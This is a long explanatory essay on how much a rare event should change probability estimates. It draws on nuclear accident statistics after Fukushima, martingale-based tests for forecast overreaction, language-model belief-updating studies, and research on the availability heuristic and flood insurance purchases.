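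As a simplified example of such a forecast, suppose the monitored machine normally fails on 1 day in 1,000, but each day there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that it develops a lasting fault, which raises the failure rate to 1 in 10. During a long quiet spell, the chance that it has the fault stays near 1 in 1,000, because a faulty machine rarely runs for long without failing. A failure is 100 times as likely with the fault as without it, so one failure raises the chance of a fault to about 9% and the forecast for the next day from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 100. If the machine fails again the next day, the chance of a fault rises to 91% and the forecast to 1 in 11.

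If 30 quiet days follow the first failure instead, the forecast falls back to about 1 in 650. With a stable rate, the forecast would take about 1,000 quiet days to return fully to its earlier level. So when a lasting change is possible, a large jump can be right, but the forecast should also fall quickly if no more failures follow.

British coal mining provides a real example. *Hidden Markov Model Applications in Change-Point Analysis* (2012) divides a record of accidents from 1851 to 1962, each of which killed at least ten people, into three periods, averaging 3.25 accidents a year until 1886, 1.15 until 1947 and 0.27 after that. In the last period, one accident in a year would have been weak evidence that the rate had returned to 1.15, since such a year is only 1.8 times as probable at that rate as at 0.27. A year with two accidents would have been 7.5 times as probable.

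Changes are much harder to recognise at the time than in hindsight. *Lagged Exact Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Parameter Estimation* (2017) applies a similar method to the coal data and finds that its immediate estimates of the last changepoint are very unstable. They become stable if the analyst waits for another 15 years of data before judging each year. With a wait of 25 or 30 years, the estimate settles on the 41st year of the record, a few years after the Coal Mines Regulation Act of 1887.

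People can respond sensibly to surprises if they know what kind to expect. Nassar, Bruckner and Frank (2019), in *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning*, asked 39 people to place a shield on a circle to block shots from a hidden cannon. In one condition, the cannon kept the same aim, but before each shot it had a 14% chance of turning to a random new direction. In the other, its aim drifted slowly, and 14% of the shots landed at random points regardless of its aim.

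A shot that landed far from the shield was surprising in both conditions. When the cannon could turn, such a shot probably showed its new direction, so participants should have moved the shield most of the way to where the shot landed. When some shots were random, they should have largely ignored a surprising shot. Participants did learn more from surprising shots in the first condition and less in the second, although individuals varied a good deal. A brain response called the P300 was larger after surprising shots in both conditions. A larger response went with more learning in the first condition and less in the second.

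These participants had received full instructions and practised with a visible cannon, so they didn't have to work out which condition they were in. After a real accident, an investigation may provide this information. A worn bearing will cause more failures until someone replaces it, but a lightning strike probably won't cause more.

### Events that bring more events

Some events make others more likely for a while. After a large earthquake, seismologists expect aftershocks, whose frequency falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time since the main shock.

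Suppose each failure of the machine damages other parts and causes an average of 0.2 further failures within a week. The chance of another failure in that week is then about 19%, compared with 0.7% in an ordinary week. The engineers should raise their forecast for that week about 27-fold, even if they were already right about how often the machine fails in the long run. To estimate how often failures start independently, they should count a failure and any further failures it causes as one event.

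An event can also make a repeat less likely, so even the direction of the revision can depend on how people respond. Some of Alexander's readers objected that terrorist attacks aren't independent, because organisations copy methods that work and governments tighten security. Since 2001, airline crews and passengers have known not to cooperate with hijackers, which makes the same kind of attack much harder to repeat.

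### How much should Fukushima have changed the estimate?

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, estimated how much the accident should raise the annual probability of a meltdown per reactor. They counted Fukushima as one accident, alongside nine earlier ones since 1959, and compared four models.

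| Model | Estimate for 2010 | Estimate for 2011 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 1 in 1,620 | 1 in 1,500 | 1.08 |
| Constant rate, with a prior from engineering studies | 1 in 2,460 | 1 in 2,280 | 1.08 |
| Rate with a steady trend | 1 in 103,000 | 1 in 31,000 | 3.3 |
| Older data discounted | 1 in 22,600 | 1 in 512 | 44 |

The paper's abstract calls the last result a tenfold increase, but the paper's estimates imply a 44-fold increase. The four models' estimates also differ by a factor of about 60 both before and after the accident.

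The first two models' estimates change little because both models assume that all reactors since the 1950s have had the same accident rate. That assumption fits the record badly. About 430 reactors operated from 1990 to 2010 without a core meltdown. At the constant rate, five or six meltdowns would have been expected, and the chance of none was about 0.4%. The third model allows the rate to fall over time. Its estimate for 2010 was very low, but it more than tripled when an accident at the end of the record made the downward trend less steep.

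The fourth model multiplies the weight of all past data by 0.814 each year, so recent observations count more. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque estimated this factor from the accident record. A statistical test clearly rejected a factor of one, which would have made old accidents as informative as new ones. They therefore rejected the assumption that accidents in different years are independent. They argue that reactors operate for decades, so the fleet's technology and safety practices change little from year to year.

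The discounting accounts for nearly all of the jump. An accident keeps 81.4% of its weight from one year to the next, so it loses half in less than three and a half years. The most recent accident before Fukushima was in 1989, so by 2010 all nine earlier accidents together counted as about 0.025 of an accident. Adding one accident at full weight multiplies the estimate by about 41, whatever caused the accident. The resulting rate of 1 in 512 implies 0.85 core meltdowns a year among the world's 433 reactors, compared with 0.02 before Fukushima.

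The statistical test also doesn't show that one meltdown makes another more likely. If accidents were independent but reactors were becoming safer, old accidents would be a poor guide to the current rate, and the best discount factor would still be below one. The fourth model has no separate term for safety improvements, so it can't distinguish the two explanations. The result also depends on the reference class. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2014), in *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents*, tried three definitions of an accident and found that the assumption of independence failed as the definition widened to include less serious ones.

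Engineers estimate the risk differently, by listing the sequences of breakdowns that could melt a core, assigning a probability to each step and combining the results. According to Lévêque, these studies typically give one core meltdown in 10,000 to 100,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. The observed rate was 11 meltdowns in 14,400 reactor-years, or about one in 1,300, counting each of the three Fukushima reactors separately.

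*Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) counts Fukushima as one accident, because the same earthquake and tsunami caused all three meltdowns, and leaves out experimental reactors. This gives 4 accidents in 14,766 reactor-years, or 1 in 3,700, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 in 1,442 to 1 in 13,548. The interval still excludes the estimate of 1 in 20,000 from a 1975 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

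Bayes' rule shows how much this record should reduce confidence in the 1975 figure. Suppose the only alternative is a rate of 1 in 4,000. Each accident is five times as probable at that rate, while the long periods without accidents favour the 1975 figure. Taken together, this evidence favours 1 in 4,000 by about 33 to 1. Someone who was 90% confident in the 1975 figure before seeing the record should now be about 22% confident in it. Fukushima alone changed the odds by only a factor of five.

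The way accidents are counted also affected the public argument. In 2011 the engineer Benjamin Dessus and the physicist Bernard Laponche wrote in a French newspaper that the probability of a major accident in Europe within 30 years was over 100%. They had calculated the expected number of accidents, which can exceed one, and called it a probability. Lévêque puts the probability implied by their data at 72%. Their data counted Chernobyl and each of the three Fukushima reactors as separate accidents. Counting Fukushima as one accident would reduce the probability to about 46%.

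Lévêque's own estimate combines both kinds of evidence by treating the engineering studies as equivalent to 1.6 meltdowns in 25,000 reactor-years and adding the 11 meltdowns observed in about 14,000. The resulting rate is about one meltdown per 3,100 reactor-years. Adding Fukushima to the engineering prior and the eight meltdowns before 2011 raises the estimate by about 10% if it counts as one event and about 30% if it counts as three. Lévêque acknowledges that this method ignores safety improvements and connections between accidents.

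The best argument for a larger revision is that the Fukushima accident revealed flaws in the engineering estimates. Lévêque reports that safety studies generally assumed a plant would regain power within 24 hours, but Fukushima was without it for 11 days. Official modelling had put the chance of an earthquake above magnitude 8 at less than 1 in 50,000 a year, but historical research suggests that six had struck that coast since 869, or about one every 200 years. Bizet and Lévêque (2016), in *The economic assessment of the risks of nuclear power accidents*, add that engineering studies assume perfect compliance with safety standards.

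The accident justifies a large revision to the estimate for another plant that relies on the same assumptions, and a smaller one for a plant with sound earthquake data and well-protected backup power. Some of this revision could have come before the accident. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque note that evidence of waves higher than 10 metres in the area emerged in the 1980s, and that the plant's operator and regulator ignored it.

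## How can a record of forecasts reveal overreaction?

Analysts often disagree about how far an accident should have moved an estimate, as they did after Fukushima, and without an agreed answer nobody can calculate an update ratio. A record of someone's successive forecasts can still reveal overreaction, because a rational forecaster's revisions have certain statistical properties whatever the news is.

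### Why rational revisions average zero

The martingale property is the rule that a rational forecaster's next revision averages zero, given everything the forecaster already knows. A forecaster who says 1% today but expects next week's forecast to average 3% already has a reason to say 3% today.

The most likely direction of the next revision may still be obvious. A 1% forecast that a machine will fail this year will probably drop slightly by tomorrow, because the machine probably won't fail before then. The small chance of a large rise balances this likely small drop. The formulas for updating a base rate balance in the same way. An event raises the estimate by v/m, a trial without one lowers it by v/(1−m), and each change multiplied by its probability equals v.

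Mathematicians also use the word "martingale" for a gambler's fortune over a series of fair bets. Aldous (2013) explains in *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability* that the probabilities of a fixed event form a martingale if someone calculates them correctly as information accumulates. Real forecasters don't list every possible event in advance and assign each a probability, so whether their forecasts form a martingale is an empirical question.

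### How often a 1% forecast should reach 10%

A gambler who bets at fair odds can't profit on average by choosing when to stop, unless they can foresee the future. This theorem limits how often a small probability should become a large one.

Suppose a rational forecaster starts at 1% on a fixed question, such as whether a certain bank will fail in 2027. We follow the forecast until it reaches 10% or the answer is known, whichever comes first. The average forecast at that stopping point must still be 1%. If q is the chance of reaching 10%, those cases contribute at least q × 10% to the average, and the other cases can't contribute less than zero. So q × 10% is at most 1%, and q is at most one in ten. In general, a forecast that starts at p should reach a higher level b at most p/b of the time. For example, a 1% forecast should reach 50% at most one time in 50.

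When a forecaster's estimate reaches 10%, the event should still fail to happen nine times in ten, so a false alarm is poor evidence of overreaction. Aldous derives a similar result for elections. If every candidate starts below 20%, an average of five should reach 20% at some point, although only one can win.

To test a forecaster against the bound, a researcher could collect 1,000 unrelated questions on which the forecaster started at 1%. The forecast should reach 10% on at most about 100 of them, and the count would rarely exceed 120 by chance. If it is 150, the forecaster probably overreacted or started too low. The count doesn't show which, since 150 would be acceptable if the forecasts should have started at 1.5%.

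### Comparing movement with uncertainty

The one-in-ten bound uses only the highest point of each forecast's path. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed a test that uses every revision. They define movement as the sum of squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty as p(1−p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

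If a forecast goes from p to r, its squared change minus the reduction in uncertainty is (2p−1)(p−r). The forecaster knows 2p−1 before the news arrives, and p−r averages zero by the martingale property, so the product also averages zero. The squared change therefore equals the reduction in uncertainty on average. No uncertainty remains once the question is settled, so total expected movement equals the initial uncertainty, p(1−p), where p is the starting forecast. For a forecast that starts at 1%, this is 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099.

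Now consider a forecast that goes from 1% to 10%, back to 1%, and then to 0 when the event fails to happen. Its movement is 0.09² + 0.09² + 0.01², or 0.0163, which is 65% more than expected. But a rational forecaster could easily produce this path. Imagine that an early report has a 90% chance of ruling the event out and a 10% chance of raising its probability to 10%. In the second case, a further report has a 1 in 11 chance of confirming the event and otherwise returns the forecast to 1%, where it stays until the outcome is known. There are four possible paths:

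| Path | Probability | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 1% → 0 | 90% | 0.0001 |
| 1% → 10% → 1% → 0 | 9% | 0.0163 |
| 1% → 10% → 100% | 0.91% | 0.8181 |
| 1% → 10% → 1% → 100% | 0.09% | 0.9963 |

The probability-weighted average of the movements is exactly 0.0099. The event happens on only 1% of occasions, but those occasions account for 84% of the average. On the other 99%, movement can be above or below 0.0099 even if the forecaster makes no mistake.

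A single sequence of forecasts can suggest overreaction if it moves enough. Augenblick and Rabin show that a rational forecaster's movement, the sum of the squared changes in the forecast, should reach 20 times the initial uncertainty at most 5% of the time. A forecast that starts at 1% has an initial uncertainty of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, so the threshold is 0.198. Reaching it would take 13 round trips between 1% and 10%.

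Many ordinary paths can provide the same evidence. Suppose a forecaster raises an estimate from 1% to 10% and then lowers it back to 1% on each of 300 questions before learning the outcome, and 1% of the events happen. The expected total movement is 7.8, compared with 3.0 for a rational forecaster. The difference is nearly three standard errors, since random variation in the number of events gives these totals a standard error of about 1.7.

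### What the movement test finds

Forecasts can move too much because the forecaster gives too much weight to new evidence or too little to what was already known. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who started at 50% and received 20 signals, each of which was right 75% of the time. An update ratio of 1.25 produced 27% too much movement, and a ratio of 0.75 produced 27% too little. Forecasters who reacted correctly to each signal but kept only 95% of their existing log-odds each time moved 14% too much. When the event is rare, such forgetting pulls the estimate up towards 50%, even if the forecaster reacts correctly to new evidence.

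Augenblick and Rabin also applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their forecasts moved 20% too much on average. Among volunteers who made an above-average number of forecasts, excess movement in the first half of the year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half, so the tendency persisted within individuals. The organisers paid the volunteers for taking part, not for accuracy, and the questions weren't limited to rare events.

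The algorithm used by the baseball website Fangraphs underreacted. It estimates each team's chance of winning from the results of similar situations in past games, and over 11,753 games its probabilities moved about 7% less than they should have. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that the relationship between game situations and results may have changed since the earlier games, or that the algorithm may group situations too coarsely and so discard information it had used before. In a large betting market, probabilities moved by close to the expected amount.

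The algorithm was nevertheless well calibrated. Calibration compares each forecast with the outcome, so it can miss faults in how forecasts change over time. For example, someone who bases every forecast on the latest signal alone can be perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts will keep swinging without becoming more certain.

### Errors that follow revisions

Another test is whether revisions predict later errors. The economists Coibion and Gorodnichenko introduced it in 2015, and *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) applied it to individual forecasters. The revision is the new forecast minus the old one, and the error is the outcome minus the new forecast. A regression estimates the slope, which is how much the error changes, on average, for each unit of revision. Rational forecasts give a slope of zero. A negative slope means that outcomes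 tend to fall short of the new forecast after upward revisions, which is a sign of overreaction. A positive slope is a sign of underreaction.

For example, 1,000 forecasts start at 1%, and news raises 100 of them to 10% while the rest stay at 1%. Four of the 100 events happen, as do six of the other 900. The average error (outcome minus forecast) is −6 percentage points in the revised group and −0.33 points in the other. The revisions differ by 9 points and the errors by −5.67, so the slope of error on revision is −0.63. Even with 1,000 questions, this evidence is only moderately strong, because if 10% had been the right forecast for the revised group, four or fewer of its events would still have happened about 2% of the time.

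Bordalo and colleagues studied 22 series of professional forecasts of quantities such as economic growth, unemployment and interest rates. Individual forecasters usually overreacted, except when forecasting short-term interest rates, but the average of their forecasts usually underreacted. The researchers explain that each forecaster exaggerates their own information but doesn't see everyone else's, so the average can move too little even though every forecaster moves too far. A researcher who wants to detect overreaction should therefore test each forecaster's own record, and one who combines several language models should expect averaging to hide overreaction in the same way.

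The slope may also vary over time. Frydman and Stillwagon (2021), in *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH*, report that the slope is unstable for individual inflation forecasters, and that none of the eight models they considered, including four based on overreaction, could explain the changes. A single slope estimated over a whole record could therefore hide periods of overreaction and underreaction.

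### The Martingale Score

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses the martingale property to study how language models reason. The score is the slope from a regression of each change in probability on the probability before the change. A rational forecaster scores zero. The score is positive if high probabilities tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, a pattern the paper calls belief entrenchment. It is negative if probabilities tend to move back towards the middle, which is the pattern that overreaction produces.

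One study tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, debatable opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a paper. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. They were told to think critically, told to argue for their existing view, or given no special instructions. A separate model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and assigned a probability after each step.

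With step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, question type and instructions. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions, 0.103 on opinions and 0.086 on paper decisions. A score of 0.037 means that an 80% belief rises by about 2 points relative to a 20% belief at each step. With debate, 12 of 18 scores on forecasting questions were negative, but none of the 18 was statistically distinguishable from zero. Setups with scores further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores on the forecasting questions.

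These results don't show how the models would react to a rare event, because the models kept reasoning without receiving new evidence. The judge was also told to give its own assessment as an independent observer, so the score partly measures how persuasive it found the reasoning. GPT-4o's judgements did agree fairly well with those of other models and two people (correlations of 0.72 to 0.88).

The score can also miss errors that matter for rare events. A model that adds 5 percentage points to every forecast after any news violates the martingale property, but its score is zero because the change doesn't depend on the starting probability. The regression's intercept, which the score leaves out, would reveal the error. If every forecast starts near 1%, the starting probabilities are too similar for the slope to be estimated precisely.

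### Why noise can look like overreaction

Both the Martingale Score and the movement test can flag a rational agent as overreacting when the researcher's readings of the agent's probabilities contain random errors (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*).

If an agent's true probability stays at 10% but one reading comes out at 13%, the next reading will probably be lower. A high reading is then followed by an apparent fall and a low one by an apparent rise, which makes the Martingale Score negative. These false changes also add to movement, by an average of 2σ² per step if the reading errors have variance σ². The regression of forecast errors on revisions has a similar weakness, because a reading that is too high increases the revision and lowers the measured forecast error.

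Akke and colleagues showed this with a simulated agent that followed Bayes' rule exactly. After they added noise to its reported probabilities, its Martingale Score was −0.035 and its excess movement was 0.024 per step, both clearly different from zero. To correct the score, they predicted the next change from the previous reading rather than the current one, because the previous reading's error is unrelated to the errors in that change. To correct the movement, they estimated the noise from how much successive changes tended to reverse, and subtracted it. Both measures returned to about zero.

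Five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose chemical and biological experiments over ten rounds. A judge model estimated from their reasoning how likely they thought each ingredient was to belong to the best candidate. Under the corrected measures, the models still overreacted to new results on all the datasets tested, and their beliefs moved most after the first results.

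This doesn't contradict the entrenchment that He and colleagues found, because the models in the biochemical study received new data. Independent noise can't explain the positive scores, since it lowers the score.

The corrections for noise may also remove some real overreaction. If a forecaster moves too far at one reading and fully recovers by the next, the record looks the same as one with a noisy reading. Augenblick and Rabin argue that large random swings in a person's actual beliefs are also a departure from rationality. A researcher can distinguish overreaction from noise by asking the same question several times before any new evidence arrives and measuring how much the answers vary.

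Noise is especially harmful with rare events because their expected movement is small. For forecasts that start at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin found that errors of up to about 5 percentage points either way raised measured movement by only 2%. But if weekly readings of a 1% forecast have errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, those errors add about 0.0104 to measured movement over a year, which roughly doubles the expected 0.0099 even if the forecaster makes no mistakes. Using fewer readings reduces the problem, and the test remains valid for any dates the researcher chooses in advance.

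### Questions that change and events that never come

All these tests assume that successive forecasts answer the same question. "Will the machine fail in 2027?" always covers the same period, but "Will it fail in the next twelve months?" covers a different one each day. If the risk changes over time, a rational answer to the second question can change predictably. For example, the weekly forecast for the machine whose failures damage other parts should jump to about 19% after every failure and then fall back. Over enough years, that forecast is almost certain to reach 10%, so the one-in-ten bound doesn't apply. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking about fixed periods, such as each calendar month, and tracking the forecasts for each period separately.

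Forecasts of an unknown but constant failure rate form a martingale, but p(1−p) is the wrong measure of their uncertainty because the rate doesn't end up at 0 or 1. Augenblick and Rabin show that the expected squared movement of such an estimate equals the expected reduction in the forecaster's variance. To apply the test, a researcher needs to know both the estimate and how uncertain the forecaster was about the rate.

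A bad starting forecast can also look like overreaction. Suppose someone forecasts a 1% chance for events that happen 5% of the time, and changes the forecast only when the outcome is known. Average movement is 0.049, about five times the expected amount, although the only mistake was the original 1%. Starting too high has the opposite effect.

A short record may contain no events. If a 1% forecast for the coming year falls evenly to zero over 365 quiet days, its total movement is about 0.0000003. Every daily change looks too small, so a simple statistical test would wrongly indicate underreaction. The regression of errors on revisions can instead wrongly indicate overreaction. If news correctly raises ten forecasts from 1% to 10%, there is a 35% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the forecaster appears to have overreacted.

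Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their test only when total movement is at least 3. For questions that start at 1%, this takes about 300 questions, which should produce about three events. Even with that many questions, there is a 5% chance that no event happens.

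## What do people do after a vivid rare event?

Few people record enough forecasts for the tests above, so most of the evidence about how they react to rare events comes from experiments and from what they buy or choose. Just after a rare event, many people act as if it has become much more likely, but when it hasn't happened for a long time, they tend to act as if it can't happen.

### Judging frequency by what comes to mind

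People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Tversky and Kahneman named this shortcut the availability heuristic in *Availability* (1973).

In one of their experiments, participants heard a list of 19 very famous people of one sex, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous people of the other. One group recalled an average of 12.3 of the 19 very famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others. Another group judged whether the list contained more men or more women, and 80 of these 99 people wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names.

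The shortcut usually works, because common things tend to be easier to remember. People are also good at judging how much they can recall. Tversky and Kahneman gave participants seven seconds to estimate how many examples of a category, such as Russian novelists, they could list in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the average estimates correlated at 0.93 with the average numbers people listed.

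Errors therefore arise mainly when ease of recall doesn't match frequency. Ease of recall should be a good guide to frequency for people who come across cases about as often as they happen and remember them all equally well, as a mechanic may with common engine faults. Newspaper readers don't see a representative sample of flights, because newspapers report crashes but not safe landings.

The way memory works can also make ease of recall a poor guide to frequency. People find words more easily by their first letter than by their third. Five letters, including K and R, appear more often in third place than at the start of a word, but 105 of 152 participants judged the opposite for most of them. Paying people for accuracy in another version of the experiment made no difference.

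Tversky and Kahneman describe a driver who sees an overturned car and for a while thinks an accident is more likely. The sight is evidence about the dangers of driving, but it should change the estimate of someone who has driven for years very little. Tversky and Kahneman didn't measure how large the increase is or how long it lasts.

### Estimated causes of death

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) tested similar judgements about real risks. They told one group of participants in Oregon that road accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, and asked them to estimate the yearly deaths from 40 other causes. They also counted the deaths that the local newspaper reported over 184 days.

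| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Typical estimate | Deaths in the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 | 36 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 1 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 1 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 278 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 | 29 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0 |

Tornadoes and lightning killed similar numbers of people, but participants thought tornadoes killed more than five times as many. They also thought, wrongly, that homicide was more common than suicide. Compared with other causes of similar frequency, participants tended to overestimate a cause more when the newspaper reported more deaths from it (a correlation of 0.59). This doesn't prove that the coverage misled them, since whatever makes a death newsworthy may also make it memorable. In a later experiment, warning people about these biases didn't enable them to correct their answers.

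Participants overestimated every cause that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimated nearly all the more common ones. These errors depended partly on the figure they heard first. A second group, which was told instead that electrocution killed 1,000 people a year, gave lower estimates for 34 of the 41 causes. Botulism killed about two people a year, but the typical estimate was 379 in the first group and 88 in the second. So a high estimate for a rare risk may only mean that someone had little idea of the answer and stayed too close to the number they heard. The difference between the estimates for tornadoes and lightning is better evidence that vividness affects estimates, because the two are about equally rare.

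These results show the level of people's estimates but not how far one event moves them, because nobody gave an estimate both before and after a tornado.

### Insurance after a flood

Insurance sales do show changes over time. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2013) followed flood insurance from 1990 to 2007 in counties containing 93% of the US population. All the floods studied were severe enough for the president to declare a disaster. Homeowners decide each year whether to buy cover, and the federal government sets prices that don't rise after a flood, so a change in sales should reflect a change in demand.

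In the year of a flood, the number of flood insurance policies per person in flooded communities rose by 8%. A year later it was 9% above its pre-flood level. It then fell steadily, and after nine years the difference was too small to detect. The average reaction was modest as well as temporary, since a town with 100 policies would have gained about nine at the peak. Floods that caused more damage had about the same effect as those that caused less, which suggests that people were revising the chance of a flood and not the damage they expected from one.

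Flood insurance sales also rose in communities that hadn't flooded but received the same local television news, by roughly 3%, about a third of the increase in flooded communities. Stations in markets with a flood broadcast more than three times as many stories about floods as stations elsewhere. Sales in the communities that hadn't flooded didn't depend on how far away the flood was or on whether it had struck the county with the most similar flood history. A flood in a similar place nearby should be more informative than a flood hundreds of miles away, so people seem to have been reacting to the coverage rather than the evidence. However, the coverage may also have reminded people that ordinary home insurance excludes floods, which could increase sales without changing anyone's estimate of the risk.

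Gallagher compared the sales with two models of learning. In the full-memory model, homeowners start with a beta prior and give equal weight to every year since 1958. In the other, they give less weight to older years, as in the model that discounted old reactor accidents.

Suppose a town floods about once in ten years and has 50 years of records. If residents remember all of them, a flood adds about 2 percentage points to their estimate of the yearly chance, compared with a quiet year, and still adds 1.6 points ten years later. If they instead forget a fifth of the past each year, their memory is worth only five years of records. A flood then adds 20 points, of which about 2 remain after ten years. Forgetting therefore makes the initial reaction larger and the later decline faster.

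The model with forgetting fitted flood insurance sales better than the model with full memory, which predicted too small a rise and too slow a fall. According to the American Economic Association's *Will there be a spike in flood insurance take-up in 2016?* (2016), sales in a longer set of county data took about 15 years to return to their earlier level, about 15 years less than the full-memory model predicted.

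A flood's effect on insurance sales can also fade without anyone forgetting the flood, if newcomers count only the floods since they arrived. Gallagher found that ordinary migration could produce the observed pattern in this way. Sales fell faster in communities with growing populations, which supports this explanation, but they didn't rise more after floods in counties with many newcomers.

Forgetting old floods is a mistake only if they still help predict future ones. Gallagher assumed that each community's flood risk was constant, and found no sign that a flood in one year made a flood in the next more likely. Where construction or a changing climate has altered the risk, people should give old records less weight.

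Someone who forgets old floods can overreact to a new one and still underestimate the risk in most years. Gallagher notes that most researchers think too few Americans have flood insurance, so a temporary jump in sales may bring some homeowners closer to the right decision. We can't calculate an update ratio from the sales, because we don't know what probability people had in mind.

Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke (2023), in *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption among US Households*, studied places where flood insurance is voluntary. They found that take-up rose 7% in the year after a flood disaster, but the increase disappeared within five years. The increase was considerably larger if there had also been a flood the year before. If the risk is stable, a second flood should raise the estimated probability by a smaller proportion than the first, because the record already contains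 one more event. A larger reaction would be reasonable if two floods in a row suggested that the risk had changed, but a second round of news coverage could also cause a larger reaction.

### Driving after September 11

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. ideas42's *The Availability Heuristic* cites an estimate that the extra driving killed 1,600 people, more than half as many as the attacks did.

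Researchers dispute both the number and the cause. To estimate the extra deaths, they compare the actual total with a forecast of what would have happened without the attacks. About 42,000 people a year were dying on American roads at the time, so a 4% error in that forecast would be as large as the whole effect. Stress or drinking could also have caused more fatal crashes without any increase in driving.

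Even a clear switch from flying to driving wouldn't show that people had overestimated the danger of flying. New security checks made short flights slower, and some travellers may have disliked the thought of a hijacking more than an equally likely death on the road.

### When people ignore rare events

Experiments on repeated choices usually find that most people choose as if rare events were less likely than they are. In a typical experiment, participants choose many times between a safe option and a gamble with a rare large gain or loss, and they learn the odds only from the results. People who instead read a description of the odds tend to choose as if rare events were more likely than they are.

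One explanation is that people rely on small samples of their experience. Suppose a drug has a serious side effect in 1 patient in 1,000, and each doctor judges it by their last 200 patients. About 82% of doctors will have seen no cases and may treat the side effect as impossible. The other 18% will have seen at least one, which suggests a rate of at least 1 in 200, five times the true rate. The average estimate across doctors is correct, but most are too low and a few are far too high. Similarly, a person who relies on recent experience will underestimate a rare event's probability most of the time and overestimate it just after the event happens.

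*Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* analyses many of these experiments and finds that the reaction doesn't simply fade. After a gamble produces a rare gain, people are relatively likely to gamble on the next trial, but least likely on the trial after that. Their willingness to gamble then rises for about 15 trials before falling again.

Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev (2015), in *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning*, suggest that people look for patterns by comparing the latest sequence of results with similar past sequences, and choose what worked best then. Because rare gains seldom come close together, this comparison discourages people from gambling again soon after one. If people just gave more weight to recent results, the effect of a rare event would instead be largest at first and then shrink steadily.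 Other researchers think that a minority of participants who rely heavily on recent results account for much of the neglect of rare events.

Rare losses produce a similar wave only when participants also see the results of the option they didn't choose. Without this information, someone who stops gambling after a loss learns nothing more about the gamble and may avoid it for a long time. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect. Likewise, a person who gives up flying after a crash misses the uneventful flights that might have reassured them.

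If real hazards produce the same wave, a survey could find a strong or weak reaction depending on its timing. This is an inference from games with small stakes and many trials, where researchers observed choices, not stated probabilities.

### Weak and strong evidence

The card experiment by Augenblick and colleagues may explain why people overreact to some events and underreact to others. Participants overreacted to weak clues and underreacted to strong ones. The researchers propose that people know which way a clue points but have only a rough idea of its strength, so they treat it as closer to average strength than it is.

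A second card experiment, with priors of one half, one third and one quarter, had similar results. In a third experiment, 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning as an imaginary game went on. A basket is usually weak evidence about the result in the first quarter and much stronger evidence in the fourth. The fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter and underreacted in the fourth, switching during the third.

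Betting and financial markets showed the same tendency. Augenblick and colleagues used prices to infer probabilities for about 260,000 sporting events, and for the future level of the S&P 500 share index over roughly 20 years. By the movement test, these probabilities generally moved too much when the outcome was far off and daily news carried little information about it. Closer to the outcome, they moved too little or about the right amount. For the share index, this shift came about two weeks before the outcome. Prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk, so they are an imperfect measure of beliefs.

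The curve fitted to the first card experiment gives a rough prediction for rare events. If the record contains ten events, one more should raise a small estimate by 10%, but people would raise it by about 16%. If the prior counts as only a tenth of an event, the estimate should rise 11-fold, but people would raise it about 5.5-fold. People would switch from overreacting to underreacting when the estimate should rise by about 80%. They would therefore overreact to another accident of a familiar kind and underreact to the first accident of a new kind. This prediction extrapolates far beyond the data, since none of the priors in the card experiments was below 25%.

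In the second card experiment, participants also gave the prior log-odds about 98% of their proper weight. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, this underweighting would raise the estimate by about 15%, whatever the new evidence was.

Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, found that surprise and complexity also affect how strongly people react to new information. Participants saw a coloured ball and estimated the chance that it came from each of several bags. They generally underreacted with two equally likely bags. With three bags, most people overreacted, and the overreaction grew as the number of bags rose to 11. Even with two bags, people overreacted when the ball pointed to the bag that had seemed less likely.

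In this account, people pay too much attention to the bag that best fits the colour they saw. A rare accident might similarly make people think of the highest accident rate they can imagine and give it too much weight. They would then overreact even to the first accident of a new kind, where the curve from the card experiment predicts underreaction. Neither experiment tested such an event.

### Stable and changing conditions

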